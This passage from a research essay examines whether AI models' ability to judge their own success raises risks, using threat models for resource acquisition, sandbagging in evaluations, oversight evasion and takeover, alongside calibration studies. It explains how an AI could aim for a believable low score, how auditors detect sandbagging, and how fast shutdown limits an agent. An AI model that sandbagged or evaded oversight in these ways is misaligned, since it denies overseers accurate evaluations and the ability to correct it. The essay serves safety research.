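In practice, someone has to read the alarm and act on it. If the agent can make five more attempts in the meantime, the average rises to about 1.9 servers. There may also be many agents. A hundred of them at a hundred firms would get into about 43 servers in total, even if the first alarm stopped each one immediately. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan and Christiano, 2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought it fair to compare a misaligned AI to a bad employee, but he thought the scale was quite different,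 as if there were ten bad employees "for every flesh and blood human". Even if each of them lost its job after one mistake, the total damage could still be large.

Many errors are also invisible to anyone who could stop the agent. An agent that tests an exploit on its own machine may fail a hundred times without setting off an alarm. If each of a hundred versions has a 5% chance of working, and failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is over 99%. Even if the agent had wrongly expected the first version to work, its overconfidence would only have delayed it.

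Even after a pandemic, people might not discover that AI had helped cause it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) considers a person who uses AI to develop a pathogen, and points out that the origins of both COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza remain unresolved. Investigators would have to establish where the pathogen came from and whether AI had helped make it. The company that ran the model might have deleted the conversations or might prefer to conceal them. The person could also have spread the work over several accounts and models, and none of those models would need to judge whether the whole project was feasible.

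Quick detection does not always prevent damage. The same post describes the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The attackers compromised the company's billing systems but not the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down anyway, and fuel ran short across the region. No AI agents were involved, but an agent could cause a shortage in the same way without planning to, because the size of the damage depended on how the victim responded.

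Fast shutdown therefore protects people best against plans that must succeed at many steps in full view, including most ways of taking over a country. It protects them much less against a single irreversible action. In Hua's scenario, people would have no error to react to until the superintelligence was already running.

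## The case that self-knowledge raises some risks and not others

The middle position is that the importance of self-knowledge depends on the scenario. It starts from the observation that an agent needs to choose its attempt well if it has only one, but hardly needs to choose at all if it can try as often as it likes.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut tried to measure the difference in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*. They wrote three threat models, which are simplified mathematical accounts of how an AI might do something dangerous, and filled them in with language models' estimates of their own success at short programming tasks. Self-assessment is a quantity in these threat models, so we can calculate how much the risk changes as self-assessment improves.

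### Choosing which jobs to take

In the first threat model, an AI acquires money or other resources. Barkan, Black and Sourbut compare it to a contractor whose clients offer it one job after another. If it accepts a job and succeeds, it earns a reward R. If it fails, it loses C, which may be a penalty or just wasted time and resources. If it declines, it neither gains nor loses.

Let f be the share of jobs the agent can do. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of doable jobs that it accepts, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of undoable jobs that it accepts. The chance that the next job is one it can do and accepts is f × TPR, and the chance that the next job is one it cannot do but accepts anyway is (1 − f) × FPR. So, on average:

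expected gain per job = f × TPR × R − (1 − f) × FPR × C

In the formula, f measures the agent's ability, and TPR and FPR measure how well it assesses that ability. If the agent can do half the jobs, and the reward and the cost are both $1, the formula reduces to (TPR − FPR)/2.

| Agent | TPR | FPR | Expected gain per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows exactly which jobs it can do | 100% | 0% | $0.50 |
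| Has a rough idea | 60% | 40% | $0.10 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Declines everything | 0% | 0% | $0 |

An agent that trusts its own estimate p should accept a job when its expected gain, p × R, is greater than its expected loss, (1 − p) × C, which here means whenever p is above 50%. Using that rule, GPT-4.1 earned about $0 per job because it was so overconfident that it accepted every job, then failed at half of them. The most profitable threshold, chosen using GPT-4.1's actual results, would have raised this to about $0.10, a fifth of what it would have earned with perfect self-knowledge. The least capable language model tested, Llama 3 70B, had the highest expected profit because it was less overconfident than the others.

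Because the new threshold removes the effect of overconfidence, the $0.10 reflects GPT-4.1's discrimination alone. GPT-4.1 might earn more from more varied work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut had no human results for comparison, and they point out that anyone might have difficulty telling the easy and hard tasks in their set apart in advance.

An agent that accepts every job earns 2f − 1 dollars per job, so it would earn $0.10 per job if it could do 55% of the jobs instead of 50%. In this threat model, correcting GPT-4.1's overconfidence raises earnings about as much as five percentage points of extra ability would, and perfect self-knowledge raises them as much as 25 points would. A developer can therefore increase this risk by making an agent better at its work, without improving its self-assessment.

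But a small advantage matters more when the agent has limited funds. Suppose two agents each start with $10 and have to stop when they run out. The one that accepts every job wins as often as it loses, so it is certain to go broke eventually. The one with a rough idea wins 60% of the jobs it takes, so its chance of ever going broke is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or about 1.7%.

The value of rough self-knowledge also depends on how hard the jobs are. Even with the best threshold, the language models did better than chance only when the share of jobs they could do was in a fairly narrow middle range. Suppose the agent with a rough idea can do only 20% of the jobs. Following its estimates then loses $0.20 per job, so it should decline everything. If it can do 80%, following its estimates earns $0.40 per job, but accepting everything would earn $0.60. Estimates this rough are useful only when neither accepting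 everything nor declining everything is clearly right.

The formula also gives the value of perfect self-knowledge at any cost of failure. An agent that cannot tell jobs apart can either accept them all, for fR − (1 − f)C, or decline them all, for nothing. An agent with perfect self-knowledge earns fR. Its advantage over the better of the two simple policies is

value of perfect self-knowledge = the smaller of fR and (1 − f)C

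With f at 50% and a reward of $1, this is $0.50 when a failure costs $1, $0.05 when it costs $0.10, and nothing when it costs nothing. An overconfident agent has more to gain, because it does not consider declining jobs. Perfect self-knowledge is worth (1 − f)C more per job than accepting everything, and this gain keeps rising with the cost of failure, reaching $5 per job when a failure costs $10.

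In these calculations, the language models only supplied estimates, and a fixed rule determined which jobs were taken. When Barkan and colleagues later let language models choose, the choices were roughly rational given the models' inflated estimates. Some models also became more selective after failing, so an agent might find a better threshold without help.

### Aiming for a particular score

The second threat model is sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately scores below its true ability in an evaluation. It might do this to avoid restrictions on more capable AIs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes two early experiments. In one, researchers instructed a language model to give a wrong answer if the right one might provide dangerous information. In the other, they gave the model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that nobody would deploy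 it if it got more than half its answers right. The model then scored lower than it did without the warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

An AI can easily score badly on purpose, but a powerful one that gets everything wrong will look suspicious. A believable score is harder to produce, because the AI can choose which questions to fail but has to predict which of the others it will get right.

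Suppose an agent can solve 50% of the questions in an evaluation, believes it can solve 90%, and aims for a score of 40%. It expects to succeed at nine in ten of the questions it really tries, so it tries 0.40/0.90, or about 44%, and deliberately fails the rest. It actually solves only half of the ones it tries, and ends up with 22%. If it chooses the questions without regard to difficulty, the general rule is

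achieved score = target score × (actual ability / believed ability)

An evaluator who expected a score near 40% is likely to look more closely at 22%.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut simulated sandbagging with the same estimates as before, though none of the language models actually tried to sandbag. They imagined a regulator that restricts any AI scoring above GPT-4.1 on a set of Python tasks, which gives stronger AIs a reason to aim for GPT-4.1's score. The simulation also included an alert for any score below that of Llama Scout, the weakest model tested. Every language model's simulated score fell well below the alert threshold, whether or not the simulation let it see all the questions in advance. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored significantly worse than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Other targets gave similar results. When each language model aimed for 70% of its own true score, newer and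 more capable Claude models missed by less, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

In this scenario, overconfidence protects people because it makes a dishonest AI easier to catch. The sandbagger also needs a different kind of self-knowledge from the contractor, since hitting a target score takes calibration and choosing jobs well takes discrimination. An agent that gives itself a 50% chance on every question, and does get half of them right, would land close to its target as a sandbagger but earn nothing as a contractor. A single measure of self-knowledge could therefore rise while one of these risks stayed the same.

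### When the undershoot disappears

The undershoot depends on the AI overestimating itself, which it can't do if it can answer every question. When actual and believed ability are both 100%, the formula gives the target score. Barkan, Black and Sourbut cite an experiment by van der Weij and colleagues in which language models came fairly close to a target score on questions they could always answer. Overconfidence can therefore expose the AI only if the evaluation includes questions that are too hard for it.

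But an AI can miss its target for other reasons. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer multiple-choice questions at a given fraction of their ability. Both normally got about 97% right, so they could not have overestimated their ability by much.

| Requested share of normal ability | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
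|---|---|---|
| No request | 97% | 98% |
| 80% | 98% | 97% |
| 60% | 98% | 92% |
| 40% | 22% | 13% |

Claude and Gemini at first barely lowered their scores, then lowered them far too much. The formula would have predicted scores close to the request, so poor self-assessment did not cause the error. It seems that to sandbag successfully, a language model needs both accurate self-assessment and some skill at controlling how often it fails, and Claude and Gemini lacked that skill when they had only an instruction to go on.

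Some of these scores are also suspicious on their own. Each question had four options, so an AI that knew nothing would get about a quarter of them right. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) draws on forensic neuropsychology, where clinicians have long had to judge whether patients are faking an impairment. A person who scores significantly below chance must know the right answers well enough to avoid them. Bad luck could explain Claude's 22%, which is close to a quarter. But when Gan and colleagues asked for 20% of its ability, Claude scored about 1%, which ignorance could not plausibly produce. Programming tasks can't provide this kind of evidence, because guesswork almost never produces a working program and the chance score is therefore already near zero. For those tasks, an evaluator has to compare the AI with weaker ones, as the simulated alert does.

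An AI that learns about its own overconfidence could also avoid the undershoot. If the agent in the example lowered its belief from 90% to 50%, it would try 80% of the questions and score 40%, as intended. It might learn that it is overconfident from feedback during the evaluation or from research in its training data. Developers might also have good reasons to train it to judge itself better. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based game to do this, so that people could tell when to trust it and when to take over. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it did not get worse at the tasks. This was a small agent in a simple environment, but the result suggests that the undershoot may not last. The same kind of training would make a dishonest agent harder to catch, because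 it could score closer to its target.

A human accomplice could make self-assessment unnecessary. Someone who knows how the AI normally performs can correct for its errors, and Barkan, Black and Sourbut expect sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in evaluations) with such help to be very hard to detect. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* with a contest between two teams. One team prepared five language models and secretly trained two of them to underperform in evaluations. The other team tried to find those two by studying the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. Sandbaggers were especially hard to spot when they had been trained to imitate a weaker model.

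The second team did better at restoring the lost performance than at detecting the deception. Once the rules allowed it to train the models, a single correct demonstration of the evaluation task restored both sandbaggers to full performance. The same training sometimes improved the innocent models too, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. People had trained the sandbaggers to underperform, so the result shows that people can make a false score look natural, but not that an AI could do so on its own.

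### Cost to the agent and harm to others

In the third threat model, an AI tries to evade human oversight. Self-assessment raises the risk here because people would probably shut the AI down after a failed attempt.

In each of these scenarios, the agent bears the consequences of failure. The contractor pays the penalty, and the sandbagger comes under suspicion. But a failed attempt may also hurt other people, and the formula for expected gain leaves that harm out. Barkan, Black and Sourbut did not try to model it, so the calculations that follow are inferences from their approach, not their findings.

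Suppose an agent encounters 100 opportunities to do something harmful, in random order, and is capable of 50 of them. It is so overconfident that it attempts every one. If people stop it at its first failure, it succeeds about once on average (50/51). If nobody ever stops it, it completes all 50 and also causes the damage of 50 failed attempts. An agent with perfect self-knowledge would attempt only the 50 it could do, so people would have no failure to react to.

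| Agent | People stop it at its first failure | Nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | About 1 success and 1 failed attempt | 50 successes and 50 failed attempts |
| Perfect self-knowledge | 50 successes | 50 successes |

Overconfidence can make an agent nearly harmless or more harmful, depending on whether people respond to its failures. If they respond to the first failure, self-knowledge makes the agent about fifty times as successful. If nobody responds, self-knowledge adds no successes, and the overconfident agent does more harm because of its failed attempts.

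Most real cases are somewhere in between. The agent succeeds about ten times if people stop it at its tenth failure, or if they stop it at the first failure they notice but notice only one in ten. In this example, each failure that people miss or tolerate gives the agent roughly one more success.

Failed attempts vary widely in how much harm they do. A wrong password does no damage by itself, while a botched attempt to change a hospital's database could corrupt patients' records. Suppose a failed attempt does a fifth as much damage as a success. The overconfident agent that nobody stops then does as much damage as 60 successes, against 50 for the agent that knows its limits. Stopping the overconfident agent at its first failure would reduce its damage to that of about 1.2 successes. It would still do less damage than the other agent unless a single failure could do about 49 times as much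 damage as a success, which is nearly as much as the other agent would do in total.

Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, applies the idea to AI companies, because probably none of them could cover the damage from a large enough catastrophe. For comparison, it cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. An AI agent is a more extreme case. It typically owns nothing and can lose at most the chance to keep operating, while the harm its failure could do to everyone else has no similar limit.

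So accurate self-assessment doesn't make an agent safe if it doesn't care about other people. Suppose such an agent correctly gives itself a 60% chance of success at a task where it gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. Its expected gain is 0.2, so it goes ahead. If other people would also lose 1,000 when it fails, the expected harm to them is 400, but the agent has no reason to consider this. An agent that cares about other people would include their losses in C, and would need to be at least 99.9% sure of success before it tried. Such an agent is safer when it judges itself well, like the well-meaning AI in Hua's scenario.

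The middle position is easier to apply to single actions than to whole plans. An agent that has tested an exploit freely on its own machine may then get only one try against a company that is watching for intruders. Self-assessment hardly matters in the first stage but could determine whether the second succeeds. The people who run a system can also change how much a failed attempt sets an agent back, for example by cutting the agent off after one suspicious action instead of ten.

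The table below sorts some routes to harm by how much accurate self-assessment would increase the danger. The first three rows draw on the threat models of Barkan, Black and Sourbut, and the others are inferences from the arguments about takeover, accidents and misuse.

| Route to harm | What failure costs the agent | Does accurate self-assessment add to the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money from jobs with a penalty for failure | The penalty | Yes, mostly when the agent can do some of the jobs but not others |
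| Aiming for a particular score in an evaluation | Suspicion and further tests | Yes, unless the agent can answer nearly everything or a person helps it |
| Evading human oversight | Probably shutdown | Yes, a great deal |
| Attempting takeover | Probably its only chance | Yes, because the agent can wait until it is likely to win |
| Testing exploits on its own machine | A little time | Hardly at all |
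| Attacking many systems that nobody watches closely | Very little | No, and overconfidence adds the damage of failed attempts |
| Destroying data by mistake during ordinary work | Usually nothing | No, it would probably make the agent safer |
| Recommending a faulty way to control a more capable AI | Nothing until people rely on it | No, since a well-meaning agent that knew its limits could warn them |
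| Helping a person who is planning an attack | Little, because the person takes most of the risk | Somewhat, though the person can often judge what will work |

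## How well AI agents predict their own success

Researchers usually measure self-assessment by asking a model how likely it is to succeed at a task, then checking whether it does. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 for question answering. Since late 2025, researchers have used it on programming, command-line work and research mathematics. Nearly every model they tested on these tasks overestimated its success rate.

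### Estimates before the work begins

In the first of three experiments, Barkan and colleagues gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model first estimated its chance of solving each task in one attempt. The researchers told it to think carefully, because failing a task it had claimed it could solve would be "a very costly mistake". The model then tried to write the program in a separate conversation. All the models still predicted a higher success rate than they achieved.

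*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested agents on tasks carried out step by step on a command line rather than in a single reply, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository. It compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights, with Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, and all three were overconfident. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

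A much stronger model greatly overestimated its success on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They later excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them. The model worked on the problems for about three weeks, with web search, computing tools and parallel copies of itself. It had expected to solve 61.7% of the remaining 87 problems, but it solved nine, or 10.3%.

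| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

Its estimates were still informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. A mathematician with limited computing time would benefit from starting with the problems the model rated highest. But an agent that loses as much from a failure as it gains from a success should not have attempted any of these groups, because the solve rate was below 50% in all of them. The AUROC is also uncertain because it depends on only nine successes, five of which came from two sets of related problems.

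The model chose these problems itself, which probably made its overconfidence look worse. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 problems and has a 10% chance of solving each. It estimates its chance at 60% for 100 of them and about 4.4% for the rest, so its average estimate is 10%, which is correct. If it then attempts only the problems it rated above 50%, it will be overconfident by 50 percentage points on those. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how well the model judges its chances on mathematics problems in general, but a better guide to how well an agent judges its chances when it picks its own targets, because such an agent will tend to pick the ones it has overrated.

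### Estimates while the agent works

Barkan and colleagues found that AI agents mostly don't correct their initial overconfidence as they see how their work is going, although the researchers had expected them to. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident.

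The Sonnet models' estimates were most informative early on, when their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve. Their confidence then slowly rose on the tasks they would fail too, and they became worse at telling the two apart than they had been at the start. A supervisor who planned to step in when a Sonnet model lost confidence might therefore never have stepped in. Several Sonnet models judged better after they had submitted their work and the prompt asked them to reflect on it. Most of the OpenAI models improved modestly at telling successes from failures as they worked.

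Kaddour and colleagues used a different measure and found that confidence fell during a task. A separate agent, built on the same model, looked at the unfinished work and estimated the chance of success when the run was a quarter, half and three-quarters complete. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, while the actual success rate was 27%. The average must have been about right at some point in the second half of the run, but the estimates fell on successful and failed runs alike, and if anything slightly further on the successful ones. At the last two checks the AUROC was 0.52, hardly better than chance.

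An agent reviewing a half-finished repair from outside may mark it down for everything still missing, while an agent midway through its own repair may treat each completed step as progress. Neither team tested this explanation, and the two teams also used different tasks and models.

Language models also become more confident when they argue a case. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates between ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each of three speeches, both sides privately rated their chance of winning. The two chances in a debate have to add up to 100%, so the average should be 50% whoever wins. The average rating was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves a final chance of 75% or higher.

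When a model debated a copy of itself, the average estimate of its chance of winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Prasad and Nguyen then told the models, correctly, that their chance was exactly 50%. The average started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1% over the next two speeches. Debating is not much like repairing software, and all ten models are now old, but the rise resembles what happened to the Sonnet models.

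### Judging finished work

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates before and after the work. Their 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which the average repair changes 107 lines of code across about four files. After each run, a reviewing agent that could read the code but not run it estimated the chance that the proposed repair was correct. Some reviewers were told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

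| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance that its repairs were correct, but only 22% were. Seeing the repair did not help any of the models tell successes from failures. The AUROC fell from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 afterwards for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, each of these differences could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction. A repair that looks reasonable may reassure a reviewer more than it should. On a task involving a web browser's dark mode, an agent that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success and named the detail most likely to go wrong. A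 reviewer that saw the repair estimated 82%, but the repair failed.

Asking reviewers to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence of all three models by 12 to 15 points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer looking for bugs correctly noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave it 25%. Reviews that looked for bugs cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

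Lower estimates reflect better knowledge only if they fall more for bad repairs than for good ones. The instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount for both, 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, and Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration by adjusting its ordinary estimates with a formula. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. Those two models seem to have found real problems, although neither difference was statistically significant.

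Asking several models for a second opinion may not help much either. Before the work began, the three models, each from a different company, agreed on whether the repair would succeed for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Arguments that some AI will misjudge its chances and act too early often assume that AIs make independent mistakes, but these three models mostly made the same mistake.

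Small models have particular trouble recognising success. Suvarna and colleagues collected 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and asked models to pick the attempt most likely to have worked. On the easier of two task sets, a random choice would have picked a successful attempt 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have done so 85% of the time. GLM-5.2 reached 65%, and Qwen3.5-9B, judging its own attempts, reached 54%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, but only one had worked.

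### Predicting running time

Agents also overestimate how long they will take, despite their optimism about success. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed them on the same tasks in separate runs.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
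|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |

All three agents gave longer forecasts for longer tasks, roughly in proportion, so they had some idea of which tasks would take a while. Earlier models had much less idea. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and both predicted about an hour and a half for most tasks, however long the tasks took. Claude looked well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were far too high.

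The agents were much better at estimating how long a finished task had taken when they could see the record of their work, which contains clues such as timestamps and the duration of each command. Without those clues, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents were typically off by a factor of about 2.6. Most of what the agents knew about their own speed therefore came from this outside evidence.

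An agent can also control its running time without being able to predict it. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told GPT-6 Astra how long to work, it finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs. But its forecasts of how long it would take when given no time target were typically off by a factor of almost three.

### Does failure correct overconfidence?

Gillen predicted that a dangerous agent would notice its overconfidence after a few experiences. Barkan and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing this on models from 2024 and 2025. They offered a model nine programming tasks, one at a time. Each task paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one, and the model stated its chance of success before accepting or declining. If it accepted, it did the task and learned the result. Everything from earlier offers stayed in the conversation.

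Half the tasks were solvable by every model in the original group, and half by none of them. Leaving out the tasks on which the models differed should have made the choice easier. A sequence of nine tasks has 512 (2⁹) possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and Barkan and colleagues used each order once. A model therefore could not use its earlier results to predict whether the next task was solvable, but it could use them to see how often its confidence was misplaced.

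GPT-4.1 hardly learned anything. It kept accepting nearly every contract, and its average profit stayed close to zero. By the fifth offer, after an average of at most about two failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts, which is the right proportion, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved considerably, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than any of the Sonnet models. At the end, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%.

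This partly supports Gillen. Some models changed their behaviour after a few failures, even though they could learn only from the conversation. But their instructions told them that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident", and that they should be more careful in future. An agent on a real network would have to reach that conclusion by itself. The models that improved also did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts, not by getting better at judging which tasks they could do. Several smaller models got worse at judging this.

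The results also depend on clear and immediate feedback. A model that declined a contract never found out whether it could have done the job, so it could not have detected that it had become too cautious. None of this experience would carry over to a new conversation unless someone saved it.

Training can have a more lasting effect. Hathidara trained a household agent to be much better calibrated using the successes and failures that ordinary reinforcement learning already records, so no extra data collection was needed. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, point out that training a model to assess itself can change what it is able to do, which makes its assessment out of date. They found that reinforcement learning was better than supervised training at combining accurate self-assessment with preserved ability. The improvement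 also carried over to kinds of problem outside the training data. Several people in Hua's thread suspected that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident. The effect may depend on whether developers reward only success or also reward accurate predictions of it.

### From estimates to decisions

The contracts also provide some evidence that a model's stated confidence is related to what it attempts. For each amount of money a model had won or lost so far, Barkan and colleagues looked for the cut-off in stated confidence that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs accounted for almost all of every model's decisions. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but they would have chosen better if those estimates had not been so high.

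The cut-offs also show how the models felt about risk, in the sense in which economists use the term. Let u(w) be the value a model places on having w dollars. At a cut-off of p, accepting and declining are equally good:

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model that has not yet won or lost anything accepts only contracts on which it gives itself at least an 80% chance of success. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives 0.8 + 0.2 · u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4. The model acts as if losing a dollar were four times as bad as winning a dollar is good. The 80% is invented, but all the models were risk-averse to some degree.

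Such caution can make up for overconfidence. If a model estimates an 80% chance of success whenever its real chance is 50%, but accepts a contract only when its estimate is at least 80%, it makes the same choices as a calibrated agent that accepts at 50% or above. A high stated probability therefore does not by itself show that an agent will act recklessly. The effect of such a threshold also helps explain how Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective when its estimates fell only a little.

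The claim that the models are rational is weaker than it sounds, however. Rearranging the equation gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p)/p) · (u(w) − u(w − 1))

For any cut-off between 0 and 1, each step up in value is a positive multiple of the one before, so any model with cut-offs would appear to prefer more money to less. The real evidence is how consistently the models stuck to their cut-offs. But each model had to write its estimate and its decision one after the other on the same line, so it may have just made the two agree.

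*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) more carefully separates agents that don't know their limits from agents that know them and act wrongly anyway. In its test, an agent first has to say whether it needs outside help for a task, without being allowed to do the task. The researchers then observe what the agent does when it is free to use its tools. In all the models tested, self-awareness was considerably worse on tasks that depended on the model's own internal abilities.

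### Does self-assessment improve with ability?

On the short Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that self-assessment improved with capability only among Claude models, with no trend in the Llama or GPT families. Each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before. The Claude models also seemed to get better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, though most were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models. On the longer software tasks, only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident as it worked.

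In the comparison by Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 was the strongest of the three models and the least overconfident. The table shows each model's success rate on single attempts. The predictions are approximate because they are the sum of that rate and the reported overconfidence.

| Model | Easier tasks: predicted | Easier tasks: actual | Harder tasks: predicted | Harder tasks: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
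| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

All three models lowered their predictions on the second, harder set by nearly as much as their success rates fell. But on the easier tasks, GLM-5.2's and Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were only about 6 points apart, while their success rates differed by 31 points. On the harder tasks, the predictions differed by about 15 points and the success rates by about 40. The models seem to have judged the difficulty of the tasks fairly well but their own abilities rather badly. All three made similarly optimistic predictions, and GLM-5.2 was less overconfident largely because its higher success rate came closer to them.

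If this is generally true, a more capable model will look better calibrated on old tasks and become overconfident again when people give it harder ones. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's record on unsolved mathematics fits that pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol's record on questions with known answers fits it too, though the gap between confidence and accuracy was much smaller. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in answers that were right about 82% of the time, though some answers marked wrong may have been acceptable. Overconfidence on harder tasks matters for serious harm because an agent's most dangerous actions are likely to be near the limit of what it can do.

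It does not explain everything. The GPT models in the Python experiment became more capable without becoming less overconfident, so their predictions must have risen along with their ability. Anthropic's models may also really be different. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find, and only mildly overconfident when it was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly underconfident in all four categories. But a model that has just answered a question has more information for judging its success than one that has not yet started a long task.

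The same difference probably explains why these studies disagree about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 had a better Brier score at standard reasoning effort (0.117) than at low effort (0.141), though high effort brought no further gain. Larger models also did better than smaller ones of the same generation. But on the multi-step software tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models predicted their success no better than other models did, and sometimes worse. Reasoning can help a model check an answer to a quiz question, but it may not help the model foresee what will go wrong fifty commands later.

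Most of the detailed experiments used models that companies have since surpassed. Barkan and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that overconfidence has lasted into 2026. *AgentTime* tested two still newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but on how well they forecast running time, not success. None of these studies repeated the contracts experiment with a current model, so the evidence on learning from failure is the most out of date.

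### Comparison with people

Models might misjudge their own abilities no more than people do, and people still manage to carry out long and dangerous projects. According to Barkan and colleagues, *Quantifying uncert-AInty* (Cash and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures. The models were generally as good as people, or better, at telling which questions they would get right. Many of the models were more overconfident after answering than before.

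The debate experiment allows a rougher comparison with people. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters rated their chance of winning at 65% on average, compared with 72.9% for the models. The debaters were overconfident too, but they seem to have changed their estimates more from one debate to the next, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with about 8 for the models.

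ffrench-Constant and colleagues had one volunteer answer all 200 of their questions, with internet access and a minute for each. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, almost the same as the 0.103 of the two best models. That understates how well the volunteer did, because the Brier score also rewards correct answers. Someone who gets a share a of the questions right, and states a as the probability every time, will score a(1 − a). For the volunteer, who got 70.5% right, this would be 0.208, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 82.7% right, it would be 0.143. The volunteer improved on that figure by 0.103 and Gemini by only 0.040, so the volunteer had a much better idea of which answers were wrong. One person is not much of a sample, though, and 50 of the questions were ones that nobody could be expected to know.

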